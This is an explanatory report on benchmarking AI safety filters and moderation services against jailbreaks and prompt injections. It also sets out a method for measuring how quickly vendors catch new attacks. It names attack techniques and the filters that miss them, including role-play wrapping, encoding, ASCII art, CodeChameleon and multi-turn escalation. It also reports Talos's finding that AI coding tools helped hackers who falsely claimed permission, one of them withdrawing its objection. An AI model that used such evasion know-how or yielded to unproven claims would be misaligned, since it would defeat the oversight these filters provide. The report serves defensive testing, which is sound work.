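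Most of the filters in these studies are open models that companies run themselves, or general-purpose models with a short prompt. Lakera Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each appear in two of the studies, and Azure's harm filter appears in one. None of the three studies tested Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor, so the results give customers of those products only indirect evidence.

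### General models against specialised products

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn ran their tests in January and February 2025 on a benchmark called BELLS. It has 330 harmless prompts, 330 borderline ones and 330 harmful ones (30 in each of 11 categories). The researchers also turned harmful prompts into 4,165 jailbreaks. Most (3,557) put the request into a ready-made story or role. Another 548 disguise the text, for instance by encoding it, and 60 come from PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies.

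The researchers asked six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. They compared these models with five specialised products: Lakera Guard, the only proprietary one, and the open-source NeMo from NVIDIA, Prompt Guard from Meta, LLM Guard from ProtectAI and LangKit from WhyLabs. NeMo was closer to the general models than the other products were, because in this test it consisted of GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

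The benchmark combines three rates into one score:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection of jailbreaks + ¼ × detection of plain harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter scores 0.5 if it flags everything or flags nothing. All six general models scored higher than all five products. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and the best product, NeMo, scored 0.820.

The paper's main results table appears to have its two detection columns swapped. It gives Lakera Guard 77.8% on plain harmful prompts and 66.5% on jailbreaks, but in a separate table, Lakera Guard's results on plain harmful prompts average 66.5% across the 11 categories. LangKit's category results average 23.4%, which is close to the 23.6% in the jailbreak column and far from the 54.9% in the plain-prompt column. The table below therefore swaps them back. The overall scores stay the same because the formula gives both detection rates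 equal weight.

| System | Plain harmful prompts detected | Jailbreaks detected | False positives on plain harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
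| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

With the columns corrected, the specialised products look better on jailbreaks than the paper suggests. LLM Guard, NeMo and Lakera Guard each caught more jailbreaks than Mistral Large or DeepSeek V3. Several products fell behind mainly on plain harmful requests, of which LLM Guard caught almost none. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect attacks, and a plain question about building a weapon contains no attack. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a real misuse filter has to handle both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. Their argument is a fair warning to a company that installs only an attack detector, but it doesn't show that the detector is bad at detecting attacks.

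The false-positive column makes attack detectors look better than they are. The researchers excluded harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak from the score because they considered the right answer ambiguous. LLM Guard's false-positive rate of 0.0% therefore doesn't measure how it treats harmless text that resembles an attack.

GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it also made the first round of labels, though two experts then reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. The 60 PAIR prompts carry 11% of the weight in the jailbreak rate, so each counts about nine times as much as a story-based prompt. The paper's abstract describes Base64, a standard text encoding, as a new jailbreak technique that some products almost never detected. Researchers had described encoded jailbreaks by 2023, so these misses show poor coverage of a known technique.

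General models often answered requests that they classified as harmful in a separate query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of such requests and Mistral Large with more than half. Calling the same model a second time as a judge could therefore stop some harmful replies.

### Plain harmful requests in BELLS-O

BELLS-O, the successor benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, tests 33 systems from 17 developers. The two benchmarks come from the same French research centre and share an author, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between benchmarks from unrelated teams. None of the BELLS-O authors works for a filter vendor.

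BELLS-O runs each specialised system only on the test that matches its main purpose, except for Lakera Guard, which it runs on both. The test of plain requests has 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, all of them clear cases and almost all in English.

| System | Type | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
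| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Lakera Guard | Hosted service | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI moderation | Hosted service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Azure harm filter | Hosted service | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not measured | Not measured |

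The best guard models and the best general models performed about equally well. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b is small enough to be chance, and it depends on a strict setting that treats "controversial" prompts as harmful. With the looser setting, Qwen3Guard would have caught 82.3%. Its 0.0% false-positive rate comes from 300 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

The hosted services did worse than the leaders. Azure's result comes from a single run. Its service covers a narrow set of categories, which explains most of its misses. In the four categories closest to its own (hate, sexual content, self-harm and physical harm), it caught 87% of requests on average, but it caught only 7% of requests for help with hacking and other cyber offences and 13% of those that violated someone's privacy. OpenAI's service caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those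 for scams and other manipulation. General illegal activities is the category that matters most for the shop's chat assistant, and in it OpenAI's service caught 84% of requests and Azure's caught 29%.

Lakera Guard had a detection rate close to GPT-5.2's but flagged one in five harmless prompts. The researchers used its default policy, and customers might get fewer false alarms with other settings.

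The general models' results also depend on their instructions. All of them received the same short question about whether the prompt was harmful. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to at most 89.8%.

Some models detect harmful replies much better than harmful prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of the harmful prompts and 92.1% of the harmful replies. OpenAI's service caught 69.9% of the harmful replies, slightly less than its rate for prompts. The replies came from an uncensored model told to be as harmful as possible, so they may be more blatant than those a jailbroken commercial model would write.

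Test prompts written by a model can also favour filters built on related models. In a first run, where one Mistral model had written part of the test, another small Mistral model caught about 97%, suspiciously far ahead of the rest. When the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, its detection rate fell to 94%, and the other systems' results changed little.

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple edits could make OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's image moderation services accept some unsafe images they had previously flagged.

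### What speed and price depend on

Specialised filters were five times as fast as general models on plain content, partly because of how the researchers measured speed. The researchers ran many of the specialised filters on rented processors, with no network delay, but reached most of the general models over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised filters were still about three times as fast. Times will differ for anyone who calls a service from another region.

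The cost of an open model depends heavily on how many prompts it processes together. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when it processed them one at a time, and less than half a cent in large batches on a cheaper processor. At the lower price, one million prompts a day would use about $4 of processor time, but keeping the processor running all day at the study's rate of $1.50 an hour would cost $36. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 for the same number of short prompts, or about $1,050 at its average price across the longer jailbreak and injection prompts. A small company without enough traffic to fill the batches might pay less for a cheap general model than for its own guard model.

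### Jailbreaks and the meaning of a false alarm

The jailbreak test in BELLS-O has 19,049 prompts, of which 1,945 contain a harmless request. The researchers made about 15,500 prompts by applying known jailbreak techniques to plain requests, and took the rest from public collections. BELLS-O used this test on fourteen general models and five dedicated attack detectors. Lakera Guard was the only hosted moderation service tested.

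| System | Jailbreaks detected | Wrapped harmless requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| LLM Guard | About 63% | 50.4% |

The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. There were only five dedicated detectors, so their median is the rate of a single one, LLM Guard.

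These rates depend on Waibl and colleagues' decision to label a harmless request inside a jailbreak's wrapping as harmless, because they want to measure harmful intent and not the form of the prompt. A vendor could reply that its product is supposed to flag the wrapping, as AWS does about the pizza request to the banking assistant. By that standard, many of the detections in Lakera Guard's 81.9% are correct. A shop's customers rarely have a good reason to tell its assistant to drop its rules, so the shop loses little by blocking such messages. A company that runs a role-play or creative-writing service would be less willing to accept these blocks.

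The vendor's defence doesn't cover all the false alarms. Two of the techniques hide a harmful request among harmless questions and answers. If the hidden request is harmless too, the whole prompt is just a list of harmless questions and answers. Lakera Guard flagged 41% of such prompts with one technique and 49% with the other, and LLM Guard flagged more than 60% with both. The median general model flagged 1% or less. LLM Guard also flagged 36% of harmless requests that the researchers had only translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, which ordinary customers may write in.

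The text around a request also affects how general models classify it. One technique presents the request as a configuration file with orders to override the model's safety rules. When the requests in these files were harmless, the median general model still flagged 43.5% of them, although it was told to check only for harm.

The exact averages also call for caution because they give equal weight to three collections, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts wrap the same sentence. Averaging only the other two gives a median of about 44% for the detectors and 14% for the general models. The gap remains, but the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 then does about as well as the typical general model. However, it detected less than half of the jailbreaks.

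A newer or larger judge doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 but also missed more jailbreaks, and the larger of two small Mistral models showed the same pattern. A company that upgrades its judge could therefore get fewer customer complaints and fail to notice that more attacks are getting through.

Seventeen of the 19 systems detected less than half of the prompts containing text drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The other two caught most of these prompts but also flagged most of the harmless ones. The weakness remained even though researchers had published an attack of this kind in 2024.

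The ranking changed again on two collections of prompt injections. PIGuard, an open detector, caught 92.1% of the injections with 0.3% false positives, while the best general model caught 69.2%. Part of the gap arose because the test asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, so a model that correctly judged an injection's content harmless was marked as missing it. On one collection, the best general models came close to the detectors.

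The researchers also compared their results on plain content with those from a run about six months earlier, a rare outside check on how a hosted filter changes over time. Lakera Guard's detection of harmful replies had risen by 7.8 points, and its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers think a vendor update is the most likely cause. Results for OpenAI's service changed by no more than a point, as expected for a filter that has stayed the same since September 2024. Some scoring rules changed between the runs, so small differences mean little.

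### What a customer with one filter gets

Xin and colleagues tested six filters on the prompts sent to seven language models and on the models' replies. They paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, such as the history of a weapon instead of its construction, and then applied ten published attacks to the models. One filter was OpenAI's hosted moderation service, four were open detectors, and the sixth was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that acted as a general judge.

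Nearly every attack was detected by at least one of the six filters. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because one of them, Prompt Guard, also flagged all 417 harmless prompts. A company that blocked whatever any of the six flagged would therefore block all of those harmless prompts. The other five would together flag between 14% and 43% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap.

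A customer who relies on one vendor's filter is exposed to the attacks that filter misses, and an attacker can keep trying different kinds of attack until one works. The table gives results for OpenAI's filter around GPT-4o against five of the attacks.

| Attack | General type | Harmful reply without a filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Pass rate | Harmful and unflagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
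| CodeChameleon | Request disguised as a coding task | 71% | 10% | 59% | 41% | 12–41% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewritten request inside a routine task | 76% | 29% | 57% | 39% | 15–39% |
| TAP | Automated rewriting | 41% | 64% | 9% | 35% | 0–35% |
| Crescendo | Gradual escalation over several messages | 43% | 76% | 10% | 23% | 0–23% |
| DeepInception | Stories within stories | 5% | 73% | 5% | 26% | 0–5% |

The last column, a calculation from the published rates, leaves out passes in which the model refused or gave a useless answer. If s is the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply without a filter and p is the pass rate, the share that is both harmful and unflagged must lie between

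max(0, s + p − 1) and min(s, p)

DeepInception's 26% pass rate overstates the filter's weakness, since GPT-4o gave a harmful reply to only 5% of these prompts. The filter flagged few of CodeChameleon's disguised prompts but 59% of the replies, which is a good reason to check both. Even with both checks, at least 12% of CodeChameleon attempts would have got a harmful answer through.

The best usable filter in the study was o3. It let through at most 2% of attempts with any of these five attacks on GPT-4o, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with 5% for OpenAI's moderation service. It cost almost one cent per item and took about seven seconds, which is too slow for most chat assistants.

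Some of the paper's other rows can't be right, because the share of attempts that passed is larger than the share of prompts the filter left unflagged. The individual percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

The ten attacks were public before the study, and their inventors had mostly aimed to defeat a model's safety training, not a separate filter. High detection rates therefore don't show how well a filter would catch new attacks or attacks designed to evade it. The misses don't show the effect of novelty either, since CodeChameleon appeared in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the filter that missed many of its prompts.

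BELLS, BELLS-O and Young's comparison all use known attack techniques, though many of their prompts are new. They therefore don't measure how much worse a hosted service does against an attack that uses a new technique.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The same product can look excellent or useless depending on which harmless prompts it has to let through.

| Product | Plain harmless prompts (BELLS) | Harmless requests in a jailbreak's wrapping (BELLS-O) | Harmless prompts on sensitive topics (Xin and colleagues) |
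| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard | 0.0% flagged | 50.4% flagged | Not tested |
| Lakera Guard | 10.1% flagged | 81.9% flagged | Not tested |
| Prompt Guard | 0.6% flagged | About 31% flagged (larger model of version 2) | 100% flagged |

Prompt Guard has the most extreme range, probably in large part because of how Xin and colleagues used it. The model gives separate probabilities for jailbreaks and injections, and they added the two together. Meta, its developer, recommends the model especially for outside material, where any instruction may be suspicious. Users' prompts are normally instructions, so ordinary requests may get high injection scores. If so, the 100% is a fair result for that configuration but a poor guide to how the model performs when a company uses only the jailbreak score.

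General models won in BELLS but only tied with guard models on plain content in BELLS-O because the two studies tested different products. The only guard model made for content moderation in BELLS was Llama Guard 4, which the researchers ran only on plain harmful prompts. It caught about 63% of them. In BELLS-O it caught 70%, again far below the best general models. The guard models that tied, such as Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, were not in BELLS.

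Two studies that measured nearly the same thing got fairly similar results. OpenAI's service caught 74% of plain harmful prompts in BELLS-O and 77% in the test by Xin and colleagues. The BELLS-O figure covers categories that OpenAI's service doesn't have, so the similarity may be partly luck.

Studies also differ in what they count as one detection. *RealHarm* (2025) tested how many documented failures of real applications moderation systems would have prevented. It covered ten systems, including commercial services, and for Azure it used both the harm filter and Prompt Shields. If a system flagged any message by the user or the assistant, the whole conversation counted as flagged. This rule gives a filter more chances both to catch an incident and to raise a false alarm. The results are therefore not comparable with rates for single prompts, though they may be closer to what an operator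 needs to know.

### Benchmarks run by vendors

Companies that sell filters also publish comparisons. Guardrails AI's index covers 24 systems and six tasks, and was one of the first to report speed alongside accuracy. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products rank first in most categories. The numbers may still be accurate, because a vendor can get a favourable result honestly by testing the harms its product covers, with the settings it knows best, on prompts similar to the product's training data.

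A combined score can hide information a buyer needs. CircleGuardBench, from the company White Circle, merges accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks into one number, so a filter that is too slow for live chat can get the same score as one that misses too many attacks. BELLS has a milder form of this problem, since LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly every plain harmful request.

Vendors may also quote results on JailbreakBench or HarmBench, which measure whether a language model resists attacks, not whether a filter detects them. Many of their prompts come from programs that searched for weaknesses in one model, so a filter's result depends partly on which model was used.

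A public test loses value once vendors can train on it. Mariaccia and colleagues kept their full dataset private for this reason, which makes their results harder to check. Waibl and colleagues release theirs to people who apply for access. Other researchers can then repeat the test, but a vendor could also train the next version of its filter on the prompts.

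## How to test a vendor's filter against new attacks

Vendors don't publish how long their filters take to start catching a new attack, so customers have to measure it themselves. The basic method is to send the filter fresh examples of recent attacks at regular intervals and record when it begins to catch them.

### Permission

A filter test looks like an attack to the vendor, so the tester should get written permission that names the accounts, dates and kinds of test. The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Sending texts to a stand-alone moderation service arguably bypasses nothing, because no model answers them. Sending jailbreaks through the filter to a model is harder to defend, and the vendor might suspend the account that the shop's assistant runs on, so the tester should use a separate one.

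In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard permission for testing AI systems. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. The shop could therefore use it to let researchers test its assistant, but not the filter it rents from a vendor.

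OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material, so their tests have to leave it out, even when they have permission to test the filter.

### Records and a control set

Nine countries and the European Union run a joint network on AI testing, which published its guidance in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards, but its advice on records applies equally well to filters. For each round, the tester should save:

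- the date, region and service tier
- the filter's version, or the fact that the request used a "latest" label
- the thresholds, categories and blocklists in force
- every text sent, with the full verdict and scores
- the version of the test code, and of any language model involved

The guidance also recommends preregistration, which means settling the plan before collecting data. For a lag test, the plan should state the detection rate that counts as a fix, the tolerated false-positive rate and the end date. Otherwise, the tester can choose a target after collecting the data that makes almost any filter look fast or slow.

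A vendor can change a filter without updating its version label or mentioning the change in the release notes. To detect this, the tester can keep a control set of a few hundred harmful and harmless texts and resend it before each round of testing. Sending the set twice on the first day shows how much the scores vary by chance. A larger shift later suggests that the vendor has changed the filter. The control set should include texts that score close to the threshold, because their verdicts change first.

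### Attacks with dates, and harmless twins

The lag starts when an attack becomes public, so each attack type needs a publication date. Research papers and vendors' notices have one. For attacks that spread through forums, the tester can only use the earliest post found, which understates the lag if the attack was public before then.

The test should also include attacks that were public long before the vendor released the filter. If the filter misses these as often as the recent ones, novelty isn't its main problem.

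Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreak test in a way worth copying. They put the same 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests through all nine groups of techniques, so a difference between two techniques can't come from one having easier topics. They also checked the results and rejected 74 translations that were still too poor after five attempts. In their separate test of plain requests, 20 of 24 filters did slightly better on model-written requests, by a median of 2.8 points across all the filters. A test of only model-written requests may therefore overstate how well a filter works.

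The test should pair each attack with a harmless request on a similar topic that uses the same jailbreak technique. Suppose filter A flags 90% of the attacks and 85% of the harmless requests, while filter B flags 70% and 2%. Filter A seems to react to the technique, and only filter B is separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

If the filter is supposed to flag the jailbreak framing itself, it is better to pair each attack with a text that resembles it but doesn't try to override any rules. For example, a role-play jailbreak could be paired with a parent's request for a bedtime story. The tester has to decide which kind of comparison text to use before seeing any results.

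### Plain requests, and what real attackers send

Real attackers often don't need the elaborate jailbreaks that researchers tend to study. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (4 August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes prompt logs from people who had used AI coding tools for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

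Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. Other users presented the work as a hacking competition, split it over several sessions, or described hostile actions in neutral words. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In one case, the operator of a mass-mailing scheme got a reply warning that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without proof, that the recipients were old customers, and got a reply withdrawing the objection.

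The study doesn't give the number of logs or how often each method worked. People who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than other attackers, so simple methods could be overrepresented. The safeguards were the AI tools' own, and vendors' filters might have done better. The models' responses also sometimes showed resistance, such as requests for proof of authorisation. Even so, the study is a good reason to test a filter on more than published jailbreaks.

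The tester should add plain harmful requests, the same requests in neutral wording, requests that claim permission, and tasks split over several messages or sessions. Requests that claim permission are hard to score because an honest security tester and a thief can send the same words, and no filter can distinguish the two from the text alone. It is better to give these requests their own line in the results, showing the share flagged, than to count them as misses or false positives.

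### Fixing the false-positive rate

A vendor can raise a filter's detection rate overnight by making the filter stricter. To distinguish this from real learning, the tester has to compare detection rates at the same false-positive rate in every round.

The tester should take harmless messages from the assistant's own traffic, since a threshold set on curated prompts can produce far more false alarms in real use. The tester sets the threshold on half of these messages and measures the false-positive rate on the other half. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in its own area of testing.

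Someone should read at least the highest-scoring messages to confirm that they are harmless. A few real attacks among them would raise the threshold and make the filter appear to miss more attacks than it does.

Measuring a filter's false-positive rate takes more harmless messages than people expect. If a filter flags ten of 1,000 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The tester needs 10,000 messages to measure a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision.

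If the filter returns scores, the tester resets the threshold in each round so that 1% of the harmless messages exceed it. This measures how well the filter can separate attacks from harmless messages. The tester should also record results at the live setting, because that is the setting the shop's customers get. A filter that returns only yes or no, such as Prompt Shields, has no threshold to reset, so an attack counts as fixed only if the false-positive rate is also within the limit.

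### Scoring without producing harmful output

To test an input filter, the tester sends it each prompt and records the verdict, without needing a model to answer the prompt. The filter's miss rate is the share of malicious prompts it classifies as safe, which the survey *SoK* calls the "pass guardrail rate".

The filter's verdict is a better measure of its lag in catching new attacks than whether the attack succeeds. The verdict is easy to collect and doesn't change when the company using the filter replaces its own model, but it can't show how much harm the missed attacks would do.

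Output filters are harder to test because the tester also needs replies for them to check. Waibl and colleagues share a collection of 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies with people who apply for access. Another option is to choose payloads whose answers break the shop's rules without endangering anyone, such as a request to insult another customer. This shows whether the filter recognises an answer in a new format, but the filter may handle dangerous topics differently. A tester shouldn't have an unrestricted model write weapons instructions just to fill a test set.

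The plan also needs a rule for requests that return no verdict. Waibl and colleagues excluded these from their rates, but counted a prompt as flagged if the provider of a general model blocked it. The shop's rule should depend on what its application does when the check fails. If the application shows the reply anyway, an attack that gets no verdict should count as undetected.

### Published examples and held-out variants

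Resending the published example shows only whether the filter blocks that text, so the tester also needs held-out variants with new payloads and new wording around them. Comparing the filter's decisions on the example and the variants with its decisions on their harmless counterparts gives a good idea of what the vendor has changed.

| Published example | Held-out variants | Harmless twins | Likely explanation |
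| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | Mostly missed | Mostly allowed | The vendor blocked one text and close copies of it |
| Flagged | Mostly flagged | Mostly flagged | The filter blocks anything in that form |
| Flagged | Mostly flagged | Mostly allowed | The filter has learned the attack |
| Missed | Mostly flagged | Mostly allowed | The published text is unusual, and someone should read it |

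A vendor may store and train on any variant sent to its hosted service, so each variant should count only once. The tester writes all the variants at the start, shuffles them into batches, and sends a new batch in each round. If the tester wrote each batch just before sending it, one batch might be harder than the last, and the filter would seem to have got worse. Near-copies should stay in the same batch so that training on one batch doesn't help the filter catch variants in the next.

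With 100 variants per round and 12 weekly rounds, each attack needs 1,200 variants. A language model can write most of them by changing the payload and the wording, but people should check a sample.

Resending the first batch in every round also helps. If detection rises on that batch but not on the fresh ones, the vendor has probably trained on the test prompts. Keeping the variants private reduces this risk, as does turning off data storage where the vendor allows it. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms now offer such settings.

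### Calculating the lag

The lag for one attack ends on the first test date when the filter detects enough held-out variants without flagging too many harmless messages:

lag = first test date with detection ≥ target and false positives ≤ limit, minus the publication date

Suppose the detection target is 90% and the limit is 1%. The filter stays within the limit and detects 35% of the variants on day 7, 41% on day 14, 92% on day 21 and 94% on day 28. The measured lag is 21 days, but the filter could have reached the target at any time after day 14, so weekly testing can overstate the lag by up to a week.

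A filter can also reach the target by luck. If its true detection rate is 85%, it has about a 10% chance of catching at least 90 of 100 variants in any one round, and about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. Requiring two passes in a row cuts the ten-round chance to about 8%. The tester can still measure the lag up to the first of the two passes.

Combining the results for several attacks into one number takes more care. In a hypothetical example, a tester tracks ten attacks for 60 days each. The vendor fixes six of them, on days 3, 5, 9, 14, 21 and 40. The other four are still unfixed on day 60.

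The six fixed attacks have an average lag of about 15 days (92 / 6). This average is misleading because it leaves out the four slowest cases. A vendor could lower it by never fixing difficult attacks.

Counting all ten, the vendor had fixed half of them by day 21, so the median lag is 21 days. Some software will instead average the fifth and sixth values, 21 and 40, and return 30.5, so the tester should state which definition applies. The true average is unknown, but it must be more than 33 days, because that would be the result if the vendor had fixed all four open attacks on day 60:

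(92 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 33.2

Ten attacks is also a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from all new attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from five days to more than 60. The test can identify a vendor that leaves attacks unblocked for months, but it can't rank two vendors whose medians differ by a week.

In practice, the tester will add attacks as they appear, so some will have been under test for less time than others. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who join a study at different times, handles this:

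share still open after day t = product of (1 − fixed that day / open and under test that day), over all days up to t

Suppose that one of the four open attacks was only ten days old when the test ended. It counts among the attacks under test on days 3, 5 and 9, and then drops out. The share still open after day 21 is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 47%

The median is still 21 days, and the recent attack hasn't counted as a failure merely because it was new.

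### How many items to test

For a detection rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the filter misses nothing in the test, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n items is (1 − m)^n. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as an upper bound on the miss rate.

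| Independent items | Margin at 50% detection | Margin at 90% detection | Upper bound on the miss rate after no misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 points either way | 6 points | 3% |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points | 0.3% |

Test items are rarely independent, and this is probably the easiest way to overstate a result. If 40 prompts share the same role-play scenario, the filter will tend to catch or miss them together. With k items per scenario and a correlation of r between their results, n items are worth only

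n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 400 prompts made from ten scenarios are worth about 45, which raises the margin from 5 points to almost 15. Made from 100 scenarios with four payloads each, they are worth 250. It is much better to write more scenarios than to put more payloads into the same few.

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends analysing benchmark results with a generalised linear mixed model. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often estimated uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. It can treat each scenario as a group with its own difficulty, so the tester doesn't have to guess the correlation between results from the same scenario.

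Comparing two filters takes fewer items if both judge the same ones. Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which two filters disagree. Suppose that out of 400 independent attacks, filter A alone catches 30 and filter B alone catches 14. The test statistic is

(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off. The two detection rates differ by four points, which could easily be luck with separate samples of 400 attacks and detection rates around 85%. Someone who compares many pairs of filters needs a stricter cut-off, because a few pairs will seem to differ by chance.

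### Changed models, biased judges and attackers who adapt

If the test covers the whole path, a change of language model can look like a change in the filter. The new model may refuse requests that the old one answered, or answer in a style that the output filter recognises less well. The tester should run both models with the same filter on the day of the switch, and record the filter's verdicts separately from the final outcomes. The International Network warns that even the same model can behave differently with different providers.

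Whole-path tests also need someone to decide which replies are harmful. A model often does this job, and its errors go straight into the result. Its verdicts should be checked against people's labels on a representative sample, and the tester can then correct for the errors. If the judge recognises a share a of harmful replies and wrongly labels a share b of harmless ones as harmful, then

true share = (reported share − b) / (a − b)

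Suppose a judge reports that 12% of replies are harmful, and the check shows that it flags 90% of harmful replies (a) and 5% of harmless ones (b). The true share is about 8%, so the judge's errors account for about a third of the reported figure. The correction becomes unreliable when the true share is close to zero, because almost all the flagged replies are then false positives. It also has to be recalculated whenever the judge changes.

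A fixed list of prompts can't show how a filter handles someone who sees a refusal and tries something else. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco tested 15 proprietary language models with both single-message attacks and attacks spread over a whole conversation. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, and whole-conversation attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so the single-message results were a poor guide to which model would best resist longer attacks. Cisco tested models rather than filters, but there is little reason to expect filters to be immune.

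Even an unskilled attacker can get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A company that can afford it should hire testers, give them a fixed number of attempts for each goal, and report how many goals they reach alongside the results of the fixed test.

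### Estimating errors in messages that nobody may read

Test prompts can't show how often the filter misjudges messages from the shop's actual customers. Privacy rules may forbid staff to read those messages, and where reading is allowed, it turns up very few harmful ones. If staff read 1,000 random messages that the filter allowed and find none harmful, the true share of harmful messages among those allowed could still be 0.3%. In a service with a million messages a day, that would be about 3,000 harmful messages daily.

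CorrectGuard, which Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft published in October 2026, uses a model to look for the errors instead. For a message x and the filter's verdict ŷ, an evaluator estimates the probability that the verdict matches the correct label y:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

The evaluator learns from labeled public prompts and the filter's verdicts on them. It can then score verdicts on customers' messages without anyone seeing the text. The researchers prepared the evaluator on 12 of 13 public datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset, so every test used unfamiliar data. They tested three open guard models as stand-ins for commercial filters.

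| Guard model | Guard's verdicts that were right | Verdicts GPT-5.4 assessed correctly (best version) | Verdicts a fine-tuned Phi-4 assessed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 76% |

The improvement is less surprising than it looks, because GPT-5.4 was a better classifier than these guards. Anyone who knows the filter's verdict and whether it is right also knows the correct label, so an evaluator that assesses 84% of verdicts correctly is also a classifier with 84% accuracy. A company that is allowed to send its customers' messages to GPT-5.4 could use it as a second filter.

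The smaller fine-tuned models are useful because they return a score for each verdict, which lets a company rank the verdicts by how doubtful they are. If the company uses the best evaluator for each guard, accepts the most trustworthy verdicts first, and stops when 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, it can accept between 24% and 36% of all verdicts. The rest would need a stronger automated check.

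The scores are not good enough to estimate a filter's overall error rate. On unfamiliar data, the evaluators' confidence differed from their guards' actual accuracy by at least 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues recommend CorrectGuard for ranking decisions rather than measuring accuracy.

Some privacy rules also forbid machines from reading the messages. For these cases, the researchers replaced each message with a fingerprint, a string of bits that preserves some of the message's meaning, and added random noise to it. This removed most of the benefit. At a 10% error tolerance, the evaluator could accept 14% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard and less than 2% of those from the other two guards.

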